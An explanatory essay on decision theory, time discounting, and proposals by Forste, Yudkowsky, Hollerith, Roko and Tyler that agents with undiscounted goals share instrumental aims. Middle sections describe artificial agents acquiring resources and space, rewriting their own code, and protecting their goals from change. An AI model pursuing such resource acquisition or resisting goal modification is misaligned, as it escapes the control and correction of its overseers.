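# Ethical rules for agents that maximise undiscounted goal satisfaction

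## What does it mean to pursue a goal without discounting the future?

An agent maximises undiscounted goal satisfaction when it does whatever best achieves its goal, giving equal weight to the goal's satisfaction at every time. The agent may be a person, a firm, a government or a machine, and the goal may be anything. Around 2008 several writers, most explicitly Richard Hollerith and Roko Mijic, suggested that such agents would act so much alike that their shared behaviour could serve as an ethic for everyone. The suggestion draws on decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes, and on the economics of discounting, which studies how people and governments weigh the present against the future.

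### Goals and the means to them

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only because it helps to achieve something else. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) illustrates the difference with a trip to buy chocolate. The shopper pockets the car keys to open the car, needs the car to reach the supermarket, and goes to the supermarket because it sells chocolate. Then the shopper hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate. The shopper still wants chocolate but no longer needs the keys, the car or the supermarket, and so puts the keys back and orders a chocolate pizza.

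People use the same verb for ends and means. They say "I want to save my sister's life" and "I want to give my sister penicillin", though someone who came to believe that penicillin would kill her would fight to keep it away from her. To separate the two, Yudkowsky sets out a small formal model. It has a list of possible outcomes, a list of possible actions, a probability of each outcome given each action, and a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number for how much the agent values it. Suppose "sister lives" has utility 1 and "sister dies" has utility 0, and she has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it. The expected utility of an action is the utility of each outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over the outcomes. Giving penicillin therefore scores 0.9 and withholding it scores 0.3, so the agent gives her penicillin.

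Penicillin has no utility of its own in this model. Its value comes entirely from the agent's beliefs about what it will do. An outcome can be a whole history, so "My sister recovers, and afterwards a black hole swallows the Earth" is a single outcome with a single utility. Someone can therefore want a sister's survival for its own sake and still refuse it if the Earth's destruction would follow. Because outcomes can be histories, a utility function can depend on when things happen as well as whether they happen.

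Philosophers call the choice of means to given ends instrumental rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason*, its most basic form requires agents to take the necessary means to their ends. On one common reading, an agent can also meet this weak requirement by dropping the end. Maximising is more demanding, because the agent must find the course of action that best advances all its ends together, given its beliefs. An agent that settles for a good enough result when it knows a better one is available has not maximised.

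Neither standard assesses the goals themselves, so "any goal" has to include goals that most people would find pointless, such as keeping a lawn exactly three centimetres high, or vile, such as making a rival suffer for as long as possible. An agent can give equal weight to every time without caring equally about every person. A tormentor who does not discount the future, for example, cares as much about the rival's misery in twenty years as about the rival's misery today.

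An agent with an undiscounted goal gives equal weight to satisfying that goal at any time, but it need not give any weight to goals it doesn't have yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes an agent that promotes its present aims from one that promotes all the aims it expects to have over its life. Suppose a woman of twenty wants to play the violin well throughout her life, but expects to care only about gardening by the time she is fifty. She can give her playing at fifty as much weight as her playing now, without giving any weight now to her future interest in gardening.

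### Adding up satisfaction over time

Economists usually put time into a utility function by adding up what happens in each period. Write s(t) for how well the goal is satisfied in year t, counting the present year as year 0, and let T be the last year that matters. The value of a plan is then

V = s(0) + β·s(1) + β²·s(2) + … + β^T·s(T).

The discount factor β is the weight on next year relative to this year. It equals 1/(1+δ), where δ is the yearly discount rate. If δ is 5 per cent, β is about 0.95, and satisfaction twenty years away counts about 0.38 times as much as the same satisfaction now. In the undiscounted case, β = 1, so every power of β is also 1 and V becomes a plain total.

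The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the discounted sum in 1937. According to Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, he thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise this sum, and he disclaimed any link between it and welfare. Other economists adopted it anyway, largely because it was simple and resembled compound interest. The formula does not require a positive discount rate. Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, points out that economists disagree about how much weight to give different times, and that a sum of this form can give every time a weight of 1.

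Discounting can change which plan an agent prefers. Plan A yields 10 units of satisfaction now and nothing afterwards, while plan B yields 1 unit a year for 20 years, starting now. An agent that does not discount values plan B at 20 units and prefers it. An agent with β = 0.9, a yearly discount rate of about 11 per cent, values plan B at 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + ... + 0.9¹⁹, or about 8.8 units, and prefers plan A. The plans tie when β is about 0.918, a rate of roughly 9 per cent a year.

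Now suppose an agent does not discount but has only a 0.9 chance of surviving each year, and plan B stops if the agent dies. The unit due in year 1 arrives with probability 0.9, the unit due in year 2 with probability 0.81, and the expected total is again about 8.8. This agent also chooses plan A, so an observer who saw only the choice could not tell the two agents apart.

| Agent | Value of plan A | Value of plan B | Choice |
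|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, certain to survive | 10 | 20 | B |
| β = 0.9, certain to survive | 10 | 8.8 | A |
| β = 1, 0.9 chance of surviving each year | 10 | 8.8 | A |
| β = 1, 0.95 chance of surviving each year | 10 | 12.8 | B |

The last row shows that the two agents can be told apart by how much they would give up for a precaution that raises a 0.9 chance of survival to 0.95. The agent at risk would give up as much as 2.8 units, because with the precaution plan B beats plan A by that much. The agent with β = 0.9 would give up nothing, because it is already sure to survive. It cares less about later satisfaction merely because it is later, and greater safety does not change that.

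### Pure time preference and its look-alikes

Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future consequence, and "time preference" for preferring satisfaction now over the same satisfaction later. The second is usually called pure time preference, and it is all that an undiscounted goal rules out. The agent can still prefer an earlier benefit because of risk, growth or opportunity cost. Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, likewise separates ethical arguments for a pure rate of time preference from economic arguments that use time as a proxy for growth.

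Risk is the easiest of these to mistake for impatience, since a constant yearly chance of disaster has the same mathematical form as a discount factor. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the UK Treasury, note that this equivalence holds only if the danger is constant and the agent cannot alter it. If the danger varies over time or responds to policy, they argue, it must be modelled separately.

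The danger must also threaten the goal, which is different from threatening the agent. Freeman and Groom imagine two societies with the same population and the same well-being at every date. People die at 65 in the first and at 70 in the second, and newborns replace them at once. A planner who discounted by each person's risk of death would give the first society's future less weight, even though it will contain just as much well-being. The same applies to plan B. If a successor would carry on the work after the agent's death, and the agent cares only that the work gets done, the agent's mortality is no reason to value plan B less.

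Economic growth gives a reason to discount future benefits when they are money or goods. An extra pound does less good for a rich person than for a poor one, so if people will be richer later, an extra pound will do less good then. Economists express this with the Ramsey equation, r = δ + ηg, where r is the discount rate on consumption, δ is pure time preference, g is the yearly growth of consumption, and η measures how fast an extra unit of consumption loses its value as people grow richer. With η = 1 and growth of 2 per cent, consumption doubles in about 35 years, and an extra pound then is worth half as much as one today even if δ is zero. The benefits of plans A and B are already measured in units of satisfaction, so growth gives no reason to discount them.

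The Green Book, the British Treasury's guide to judging public projects, uses a discount rate of 3.5 per cent for the first thirty years. According to Freeman and Groom, 0.5 percentage points of that are pure time preference, 1 point is an allowance for catastrophic and similar risks, and 2 points are for growth. An official who rejected only pure time preference would still discount at 3 per cent. Freeman and Groom question the allowance for risk, however. They calculate that a 1 per cent yearly risk that society will end means a 63 per cent chance that it will have ended within a century, and they advise against using such a risk to set the rate of pure time preference. Greaves notes that the 0.1 per cent in Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change is often listed as pure time preference but is really an allowance for extinction.

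Opportunity cost is what the agent could have done with a benefit had it come sooner. Someone who takes $100 now over $200 in ten years may be impatient, or may expect to turn the $100 into more than $200 by then, by earning more than about 7.2 per cent a year. An agent with no time preference would also take the $100 if it expected that return.

In real decisions, these motives are mixed. Frederick and colleagues describe how the US military, to reduce its numbers, offered more than 60,000 people either a lump sum or a yearly payment. One typical serviceman could have $22,283 at once or $3,714 a year for eighteen years, a total of $66,852. The two offers were generally equal in value at a discount rate of 17.5 per cent. Interest rates were 7 per cent, yet over half of the officers and over 90 per cent of the enlisted personnel took the lump sum. At 7 per cent, the yearly payments in the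 example were worth at least $37,000, so an agent that did not discount the future and could save and borrow at that rate would have taken them. Impatience may not fully explain these choices, since some people may have had expensive debts and others may have worried that the yearly payments would not keep up with inflation.

An experiment by Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma, which Frederick and colleagues also report, suggests how much certainty can matter. When both sums were certain, 82 per cent of respondents preferred 100 Dutch florins now to 110 in a month. When each sum had only a 50 per cent chance of being paid, 39 per cent preferred the earlier one, although the delay and the ratio between the sums were the same. After reviewing dozens of attempts to measure time preference, Frederick and colleagues suspect that many choices would imply a much lower discount rate, possibly even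 zero, if researchers could separate time preference from everything else that affects them. This is a conjecture, but it does mean that a high measured rate is poor evidence of how much people care about later times as such.

An agent that does not discount the future still has reason to act quickly when delay would reduce how much it achieves in total. If its goal is to save someone with pneumonia, it has reason to give penicillin today because the drug may not work next week. In other cases, an opportunity may close, a rival may arrive first, or money invested this year may earn more than money invested next year. If a repair would yield one unit of goal satisfaction a year until a fixed date, each year of delay loses one unit.

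### What counts as satisfying a goal

The sum needs a score for each year, and goals can be scored in different ways. Many goals, such as climbing a mountain or proving a theorem, are reached once. One way to score such a goal is to give 1 unit in the year of success and nothing in any other year. An undiscounted agent then cares only about the chance of ever succeeding. It will prefer a plan with a 0.95 chance of success in ten years to a plan with a 0.9 chance this year, while an agent with β = 0.9 values the slow plan at only about 0.33 and takes the quick one. Another way is to give 1 unit for every year in which the goal stands achieved. If twenty years count, the quick plan now scores 18 and the slow plan 9.5, so the undiscounted agent also prefers the quick plan. The right scoring depends on whether the agent wants the theorem proved at some time or wants the world to have the proof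 for as long as possible, which setting β = 1 does not settle.

Other goals are conditions to keep up, such as peace between two countries or a lamp burning in a lighthouse. The natural score is 1 for each year in which the condition holds, so the undiscounted total is the number of good years, and a lapse lowers it by the same amount whenever it comes. However, as Frederick and colleagues stress in the case of well-being, adding up years cannot reflect a concern for the pattern of good and bad years. A keeper who wants the lamp never to go out would see a large difference between one dark year in twenty and none, but the sum falls by only one unit in twenty. The keeper's goal still treats all times alike, since a lapse in any year would defeat it, but expressing it requires a utility function over whole histories.

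Finally, some goals have no upper limit, such as having as many trees or as much knowledge as possible. An agent that wants trees must decide whether to count the trees standing in each year or every tree that ever grows. A tree that lives for a century counts a hundred times under the first method and once under the second. Growth also matters more for such goals. Suppose an agent holds a resource that grows by 5 per cent a year and can convert each unit into one unit of satisfaction at any time. With β = 0.9, it converts everything at once, since waiting a year multiplies the value by 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945. With β = 1 and a twenty-year horizon, it waits until the last year and gets about 2.5 times as much satisfaction as it would have by converting at the start. If there were no last year, waiting another year would always be better.

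## Who proposed an ethic for all such agents, and what does it prescribe?

An agent that values later years as much as earlier ones often has reason to save, build and learn before doing much else. From the mid-1990s, several writers noticed that this holds for many goals, and some recommended these preparations to everyone. Their proposals sound alike but involve three different rules.

- **Effectiveness rule:** whatever your goal is, weigh all times equally and act so as best to achieve it.
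- **Common-means rule:** do what nearly every undiscounted goal would recommend, as a means to your own goal.
- **Common-end rule:** adopt those shared means as your final goals.

For example, a lighthouse keeper might want the lamp to burn on as many nights as possible. Under the effectiveness rule, the keeper does whatever produces the most lit nights. Under the common-means rule, the keeper stores oil and studies the weather, because almost anyone with a lasting goal would want reserves and knowledge, but the oil is still for the lamp. Under the common-end rule, the keeper wants the oil and the knowledge for their own sake. On the last night, when the tank is full and nobody will need the oil tomorrow, a keeper following either of the first two rules lights the lamp, but one following the common-end rule has no reason to.

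The effectiveness rule leads to the common-means rule only if different goals require the same means. Even then, the keeper would need another reason to stop caring about the lamp.

### Forste: keep your options open

An early version of the common-end rule appears in *Re: Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic* (Forste, 1996), a message to the Extropians mailing list, whose members discussed how technology might extend human life and abilities. Forste was answering a correspondent who distrusted all goals that people hold for their own sake. The correspondent's example was a desire for honey. Either the desire is a quirk of the mind, and so a stupid goal, or it has a cause such as the need for calories, in which case honey is only a means to staying alive and healthy.

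Forste replied that the desire to stay alive and healthy is "stupid" in the same sense, since it too comes from how a mind happens to be arranged. He then imagined a perfect Stoic, someone with complete control over what pleases and displeases them. This person cannot choose an activity because it is enjoyable, since they could make themselves enjoy any other. For such a person, Forste wrote, "perhaps all that's left as a rational goal is to keep your options open", and to open them as wide as possible. He called this aim "generalizable extrinsicity", using "extrinsic" to mean instrumental.

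Forste noted that a means implies some further end. His correspondent preferred extrinsic goals in general but named no end that they served, so Forste concluded that the correspondent's main intrinsic goal was generalizable extrinsicity.

The argument has a gap. Open options are valuable to someone who expects to want something later but does not yet know what. The perfect Stoic may have no such expectation, and someone who will never prefer one outcome to another gains nothing from being able to choose between them. The argument also applies only partly to actual people. Forste observed that people can learn to enjoy nearly anything over the long term, but that is well short of complete control over what they want.

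Forste recommended tolerating "frivolous" goals, including one's own, because nobody can tell in advance which pursuits will prove useful. He pointed out that Apollonius's study of conic sections lay unused for almost two thousand years until Kepler applied it to astronomy. Forste did not discuss discounting, but anyone who values Apollonius's work for its eventual use must discount very little. At a pure time preference rate of 1 per cent a year, a benefit 1,800 years away has about one sixty-millionth of the weight of the same benefit now.

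### Yudkowsky's interim goal

Yudkowsky (1998) began from an agent with no goals or values. He argued, in what he called the "Interim logic", that either every goal has zero value or at least one goal has some value. If every goal has zero value, no action is better than any other, so the agent can act as if some goal has value, even though it does not know which.

Yudkowsky thought that a mind more intelligent than any human could work out what that goal is and would be more useful for reaching it. He concluded that the agent's interim aim should be to create such a mind. He called this event the Singularity and made it his "root supergoal". He also challenged anyone to find a shorter chain of logic that did not assume its conclusion.

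Yudkowsky (1999) presented the idea to a general audience in a long web page, *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*. He described a feedback effect in which people use technology to enhance intelligence, and the enhanced minds are better at enhancing intelligence further. He wrote that humanity's role is to become or create its successors, but he left open what the successors would be for: "Whatever the ultimate ends of existence, we might live to see them."

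A later forum post, *What does Eliezer Yudkowsky think of the meaning of life now?*, summarises this page's conclusion as "the meaning of life is the Singularity". This slightly overstates the interim argument, in which the Singularity matters because the agent does not yet know what has value. Once a superior mind had found the right goal, the Singularity would need no value of its own. The proposal is therefore closer to the common-means rule than to the common-end rule, although, unusually, the agent's own goal is still unknown.

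By March 1999, in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Yudkowsky had separated the argument from the idea that there is a single true morality for the superior mind to discover. He wrote that an artificial agent need only assume that one option in each choice is "most correct", and that readers could add "to the AI" if they wished. This makes the argument easier to accept but less useful as a common ethic, because if the most correct option differs from one agent to another, the agents may all search for it and reach different answers.

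A thought experiment from the previous month shows how agents with different kinds of goal can act alike. *Comparative AI disasters* (Yudkowsky, 1999) compares two artificial agents that differ only in their goal systems. One starts with a fixed goal of maximising joy. The other has an interim goal system that, for this comparison, treats pleasure as a guide to what is good. Yudkowsky expected the two to make the same choices at first but report different reasons for them.

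Then each agent redesigns the part of itself that handles goals. The interim agent can rebuild its goal from reasons spread throughout its knowledge. The other agent has no recorded reasons for pursuing pleasure, so it may treat the goal as a leftover from bad design and discard it. Someone who had watched only their early choices would not have foreseen this difference. Yudkowsky did not test this, and the agents agree at the start only because he set both to pursue pleasure.

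Yudkowsky soon moved away from these ideas. In a later message, *Re: The Quest for the Purpose of Life*, he called the web page "a bit obsolete" in light of his newer work on making artificial agents friendly to people. On his website, he describes everything he dated 2002 or earlier as completely obsolete.

### Hollerith's goal system zero

Richard Hollerith had been thinking about this kind of ethic for longer than Roko. Under his version, goal system zero, the agent should make the process that implements goals more secure and robust, and refine the model of reality available to that process. Hollerith expected the security work to involve sending machines from Earth in every direction at a large fraction of the speed of light, and acquiring the ability to perform vast computations. He thought physics and cosmology were the most important subjects for the model of reality.

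He explained where these prescriptions come from in forum comments that he posted as Richard_Hollerith2. Suppose one agent wants as many novel experiences as possible in the region it controls, and another wants as many gold atoms there as possible. He argued that their initial moves would be the same:

- secure a supply of electricity and whatever else the agent needs to keep functioning;
- gain control over its own intelligence, which probably means learning to rewrite its source code reliably;
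- look for other goal-directed systems nearby, find out how far their goals clash with its own and how well they could compete, and negotiate where possible to avoid outcomes that leave the parties worse off in total;
- check its model of reality and extend it, for example to physics in extreme gravity or ten billion light years away.

Which item comes first depends on the agent's circumstances. So far, Hollerith is describing what agents would do as a means to their own goals. His ethic adds that "everyone should pursue those common instrumental values as an end in themselves", which is the common-end rule in its plainest form.

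Hollerith stated the goal in more detail as maximising the ability of "the space, time, matter and energy" under a person's control to supply its own needs, control its own intelligence, and so on. Read literally, this goal concerns what that region can do, whoever is in charge of it, so anyone who could hand it over to a more capable successor would have a reason to do so. Hollerith seems to accept this, as he expected engineered intelligences to make humans obsolete.

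Hollerith's ethic does not treat happiness as an end. He called the squandering of potential "the greatest evil", and wrote that devoting a billion galaxies to fun would squander them just as much as devoting them to experiments in pain. He held that what matters is the state in which reality "ends up", and that human experiences matter only because knowing about them helps to predict and control how useful those humans are. He applied this to his own life too, saying that he valued even friendship and love as means.

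Hollerith wrote that the usefulness of goal system zero for every goal was not a good reason to value it intrinsically. He used the shared list only because it was the quickest way he knew to explain the goal, and in that discussion he did not say what convinced him most. He also credited a writer named Garcia, who had spent thirty years discussing the same ethic with anyone who seemed sincere about it, but he warned readers about the eccentric scientific opinions in Garcia's book.

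Elsewhere in his comments, Hollerith argued for having very few final goals. He thought Occam's razor, the principle that a simple set of beliefs is better than a complex one if all else is equal, should apply to moral beliefs too. He held that nothing counts as evidence for or against a moral belief, so experience should make a person's factual beliefs more complex but not their moral beliefs. Even if this is right, it does not single out goal system zero, because the goal "make as many gold atoms as possible" is at least as simple.

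### Roko's universal instrumental values

Roko Mijic made a similar proposal on his blog, *Transhuman Goodness*, in 2008. Under his proposal, people would adopt universal instrumental values as ends. These are the things that almost any agent would pursue as means, and his examples included creativity.

Under the proposal, an agent considers a wide range of possible agents with different final goals and works out what each would pursue as a means. It then adopts as its own final goal whatever nearly all of them would pursue as a means. They can't all share a means, because for any given action, some possible agent has the final goal of avoiding it.

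Roko thought this made his values more objective than philosophers' lists of intrinsic goods, such as William Frankena's, which includes life, consciousness, health and strength. People disagree about what belongs on such a list, whereas which means would serve a given set of goals is a factual question. The answer depends on which agents to include and how much weight to give each kind. A survey that included many agents with short-lived goals, for example, would find less demand for long-term research. The last step, from "nearly all agents want this as a means" to "I should want it as an end", is a value judgement rather than a result of the survey. Yudkowsky attacked that step in 2008, and Roko later conceded most of the criticism.

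A commenter named Carl pointed out to Roko that an agent that wants more suffering than pleasure and an agent that wants the reverse would each want power for agents of its own kind, and that each might prefer all agents together to have less power if that served its own aim. Roko clarified that he had meant each agent "considered in isolation". Both agents would conclude that they should acquire power for themselves, which is a much weaker kind of agreement than wanting the same world.

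His ambitions for the idea were limited. He said he was trying to formalise transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to go beyond human limits. He opposed writing any new philosophical idea, including his own, into the goals of a powerful artificial agent, and preferred to start from the values people already have. After the criticism, he suggested calling such values "objectively canonical" rather than "objectively right".

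### Tyler and "God's utility function"

Tim Tyler used the phrase "God's utility function", the title of a 1995 *Scientific American* article by the biologist Richard Dawkins. In his book *River Out of Eden*, published the same year, Dawkins asked readers to imagine that a divine engineer had made living creatures, and to work out what the engineer was trying to maximise. His answer was the survival of DNA.

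Tyler says in *God's Utility Function* that living things maximise the production of entropy. Entropy is roughly a measure of how far energy has spread into forms that can no longer do useful work. Organisms find ordered sources of energy, use them to grow and reproduce, and give off heat and waste. Rainforests are very good at turning sunlight into heat. Tyler prefers this account to Dawkins's because it also covers other self-organising systems, such as flames.

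Tyler's essay describes what living things do and recommends nothing. Its description of their aim is also open to doubt, because almost any physical process increases entropy, including many that nobody would say have a purpose.

Another difficulty is that whether an organism maximises entropy depends on the period over which the entropy it produces is added up. The physical mechanism that Tyler cites, from work by Roderick Dewar, does not involve anticipating the future. A system that changes at random is likely to move towards higher entropy because high-entropy states are more common. Tyler notes that organisms, by contrast, store resources in fat, batteries and reservoirs in anticipation of shortages. An animal that puts on fat produces less entropy today than it could.

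In later forum discussions Tyler used the phrase more broadly, for the behaviour he expected of almost any agent with long-term goals. He also renamed it "Shiva's values", after the Hindu god of destruction, creation and transformation. He regarded Hollerith's and Roko's proposals, and the researcher Steve Omohundro's "basic AI drives", as much the same idea. However, Tyler left out the step of turning means into ends, which he thought less sensible than the rest.

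| Author | What agents share | Means or end? | Nearest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forste | Wider options | End, for agents that can choose what pleases them | Common-end, tentatively |
| Yudkowsky, 1998–99 | Creating a superior intelligence | Means to a goal not yet known | Common-means, provisionally |
| Hollerith | A secure goal-implementing process and an accurate model of reality | End for everyone | Common-end |
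| Roko | Whatever nearly all agents pursue as means | End | Common-end |
| Tyler | Control of space and resources | Means to long-term goals | Common-means, mainly as a prediction |

None of these writers offered the effectiveness rule as a complete ethic, though Hollerith, Roko and Tyler all assume agents that pursue their goals effectively. A tormentor who plans well and does not discount the future would satisfy the rule.

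The common-means and common-end rules can also conflict. An agent that wants gold will get less of it if it stops wanting gold, so it has reason to protect its present goal. Nearly every other agent has the same reason, so keeping one's own goals is a common means. Carl remarked to Hollerith that avoiding transformation into goal system zero is itself a nearly universal instrumental value. Hollerith replied that the same is true of almost every other goal system, and that being easy to lose does not make a goal worth being loyal to. He fairly defends goal system zero as an end, but concedes that an agent following the common-means rule would normally refuse to adopt it.

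### Why the absence of a discount matters

Tyler argued that agents that are serious about their long-term goals will take control of large amounts of space and resources before they do very much else, to avoid disasters such as being "eaten by aliens". He added that an agent could avoid this behaviour by discounting the future or accepting extra constraints, but it would then be less likely to achieve its long-term goal.

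Suppose an agent that wants gold has a thousand years to act. It can mine nearby deposits and get 1 unit of satisfaction a year from the start. Or it can get nothing for a century while it builds power stations, defences and spacecraft, and then get 10 units a year for the remaining 900.

| Pure time preference | Mine at once | Build for a century first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 9,000 | Build |
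| 1 per cent a year | 101 | 373 | Build |
| 5 per cent a year | 21 | 1.6 | Mine |

The choice changes at about 2.3 per cent. If preparation multiplies the yearly yield by k after a delay of D years, and the future is long enough for its end not to matter, preparation is better when

k × β^D > 1, or equivalently δ < k^(1/D) − 1.

An agent can therefore discount a little and still behave as Tyler predicts, provided that the gain is large or arrives soon. For very long projects, the rate must be tiny. If preparation would multiply the yield a billion times but take a billion years, the agent must discount by less than about two millionths of 1 per cent a year. Hollerith's plan to send machines out in all directions is such a project. An agent with any ordinary discount rate would value the plan's early stages only for what they brought in soon.

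Discounting also reduces how much an agent would give up for safety. In the example, the undiscounted builder's future is worth 9,000 units, so it would give up to 90 to remove a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. The agent that discounts at 5 per cent has a future worth only 21 units, and would give up about 0.2. This helps explain why security is so prominent in goal system zero and in Tyler's account.

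The two agents measure the loss that Tyler mentions differently. The agent that mines at once gives up 8,000 units of the undiscounted total. But it discounts at 5 per cent, and by that measure it gains about 19 units by not building, so the loss gives it no reason to change its mind.

Taken strictly, Hollerith's concern with the state in which reality ends up puts all the weight on the final state, so it is not an undiscounted goal. Both kinds of goal give an agent reason to prepare for the distant future, but they can lead to different uses of the results. An agent that cares only about the final state would give up 900 years of gold for a slightly better last year.

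Constraints can prevent the behaviour without any discounting. Tyler's example was an artificial agent whose utility function includes a clause to switch itself off in 2100. If such an agent had started work in 2008, it could have weighed all 92 years equally and would still have mined at once, because a century of preparation would have produced nothing before it switched off.

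## Is it irrational to care less about later times?

In the gold example, an agent with a pure time preference of 5 per cent a year mines at once, while an agent with none spends a century building. Whether an ethic for agents without a time discount also applies to the agent that mines depends on whether pure time preference is irrational. If it is, the agent that mines is making a mistake, and the ethic applies to it as much as to the builder. If it is not, the ethic covers only some of the possible agents, and the agent that mines has no reason to imitate them.

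Near bias is a preference for having good experiences sooner and bad ones later. Until fairly recently, most philosophers thought it irrational, according to *Against a Normative Asymmetry between Near- and Future-bias*. Economists mostly disagree. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks any discounting of future utility is irrational, but Rizzo and Whitman reply in *Escaping Paternalism Book Club* that both neoclassical and behavioural economists accept discounting and object only to inconsistent rates.

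### Is a difference in time arbitrary?

Sullivan (2014), in *Featured Philosop-her*, recalls that Plato recommended learning an "art of measurement" to overcome the urge to discount the distant future. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick wrote that "the mere difference of priority and posteriority in time" is no reasonable ground for caring more about one moment's experience than another's. But he accepted that a person may prefer a present good because it is more certain. John Rawls made a similar argument in 1971. According to *Bias Towards the Future*, both men held that we have no reason to care more about our well-being at one time than at another just because that time is closer to the present.

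Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, applied the idea to a whole society in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928). He assumed that the society would not discount later enjoyments, because discounting them is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". He gave no further argument. Three years earlier he had told a Cambridge discussion society that the world would eventually cool and everything would die, but that its "present value at compound discount is almost nothing". The two remarks are compatible if he was describing his own feelings in 1925 and how a society ought to plan in 1928.

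Ramsey's explanation would make discounting a kind of error. Someone who pictures next year's toothache too faintly will underestimate how bad it will be, and will care more about it after picturing it properly. However, an agent could predict the toothache perfectly, and so have no false belief to correct, but still care less about it because it is a year away.

Sullivan's *Time Biases* (2018) uses two principles to argue against near bias. Under the Success Principle, a rational agent always prefers that the rest of her life go as well as possible. Near bias conflicts with this when it leads her to take a small good now over a greater good later. Under the Non-Arbitrariness Principle, a prudentially rational agent's preferences do not respond to arbitrary differences, and Sullivan holds that distance in time is one. Greene, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time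 Bias*, illustrates the charge with someone who favours one cookie now because it comes sooner. A believer in temporal neutrality faults this choice because it lowers the pleasure the person can expect.

The Success Principle needs a measure of how well a life goes. If the measure is total pleasure, someone who chooses 10 units over 15 because the 10 come earlier does worse. Other goals may have no measure apart from what the agent wants. For example, an agent that wants gold soon does not get more of what it wants by waiting for a larger pile.

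The Non-Arbitrariness Principle has a similar limit. An agent might want to keep a lawn at exactly three centimetres, and nobody asks the agent to justify preferring three centimetres to four. It would be odd to demand a justification only for preferring a neat lawn this year to a neat lawn next year. The principle is a stronger objection to someone who claims to care only about pleasure, because that claim already implies that dates do not matter.

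Most people also have a bias towards the future, preferring pain to be behind them rather than ahead. Parfit imagined a patient who wakes up in hospital and cannot remember whether he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it later today. Most people in his place would hope for the ten hours, although that means more pain overall. Greene and Sullivan (2015) argue in *Against Time Bias* that those who reject near bias should reject this preference too and become neutral about all times. A reader who finds the patient's hope reasonable can use the same comparison to conclude that position in time is sometimes a good reason for a preference. Podgorski (2025), in a recent guide to the subject, *Rationality and Time Bias*, remarks that it is surprisingly hard to justify the distinctions that common sense draws between these attitudes.

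### What consistency requires

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz asked whether someone who makes the best plan today will still want to follow it later. He answered that it depends on how the weight they give to future satisfaction falls with delay.

Suppose an agent can have either 10 units of satisfaction in year 5 or 15 units in year 6. It uses a hyperbolic discount function, which gives satisfaction τ years away a weight of 1/(1 + τ). In year 0 the 10 units are worth 10/6, or about 1.67, and the 15 units are worth 15/7, or about 2.14, so the agent plans to wait for the 15. In year 5 the 10 units count in full, while the 15 units are still a year away and worth only 7.5. The agent now takes the 10, even though it has learned nothing new and the rewards have not changed.

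| Weight on satisfaction τ years away | In year 0: value of 10 units / 15 units | In year 5: value of 10 units / 15 units | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(1 + τ) | 1.67 / 2.14 | 10 / 7.5 | Plans for 15, takes 10 |
| 0.9^τ | 5.90 / 7.97 | 10 / 13.5 | 15 both times |
| 0.6^τ | 0.78 / 0.70 | 10 / 9 | 10 both times |
| 1 | 10 / 15 | 10 / 15 | 15 both times |

In *Rationality and Time*, Parfit (1984) shows such a reversal with two curves, one for the person's concern about each reward. Each curve is steepest just before its reward arrives, and the person's preference changes where the curves cross. In the example above, they cross in year 4, when both options are worth 5 units.

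The agents with weights of 0.9^τ and 0.6^τ discount heavily but never change their minds. To see why, write D(τ) for the weight on satisfaction τ years away, with D(0) = 1. In year 0 the choice between the two rewards depends on the ratio D(6)/D(5). In year 5 it depends on D(1)/D(0). If the agent is to rank every such pair of rewards the same way at both times, the ratios must be equal, and the same goes for all other delays:

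D(τ + 1)/D(τ) = D(1)/D(0) = β, and therefore D(τ) = β^τ.

This is exponential discounting, the formula that Samuelson proposed. The derivation shows that β must be constant but does not fix its value, which can be 0.6, 0.9 or 1, or more than 1 for an agent that cares more about later times. The agent that mines at once can therefore be consistent without adopting β = 1.

Ramsey had already seen part of this in 1928. He noted that if people discounted the first fifty years at a higher rate than later years, they would compare enjoyments in 2000 and 2050 at the lower rate, but the people alive in 2000 would compare them at the higher one. He concluded that a society whose generations share the same preferences could discount only at a constant rate.

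*Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) also derives the exponential model from conditions on preferences between dated sums of money. One of these, a form of stationarity, is that delaying two rewards equally should not change which one the agent prefers. Another is that receiving the same sum later is always worse. This second condition rules out a zero discount rate, so the result supports a constant rate but cannot be used to decide whether to discount at all.

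Inconsistency can be costly. Suppose the hyperbolic agent owns the right to 10 units in year 5. In year 0 it would pay a trader a small fee to exchange this for 15 units in year 6. In year 5 it would pay another fee to reverse the exchange, so it would have its original 10 units but have lost two fees. Yudkowsky used a similar example in 2008 and said that such an agent must wage war against its future selves. A commenter replied that an agent that foresees the second exchange will not pay for the first. That agent saves the fees but still ends up with the 10 units, which it liked less in year 0. It can get the 15 only by binding itself in advance, for example by paying someone to hold the reward until year 6.

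Some theorists do not treat preference reversals as a defect. *Function-coherent gambles* (2025) describes exponential discounting as the benchmark for consistency over time but says that it often fails to match observed choices. The paper uses hyperbolic discounting to model reversals within a framework of rational choice. If this is right, rationality does not require consistency over time, and consistency provides even less support for β = 1.

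### Dates, delays and two kinds of invariance

The derivation assumes that an agent discounts by delay, meaning how far in the future something is when the agent evaluates it. Rasmusen, in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, distinguishes this from discounting by calendar date. For example, an agent might always give 2031 half the weight of 2030 and give every other year the same weight as the year before it. This preference may seem bizarre, and the agent's yearly discount rate is not constant, but its plans stay consistent over time because it compares 2030 with 2031 the same way in 2027 as in 2030.

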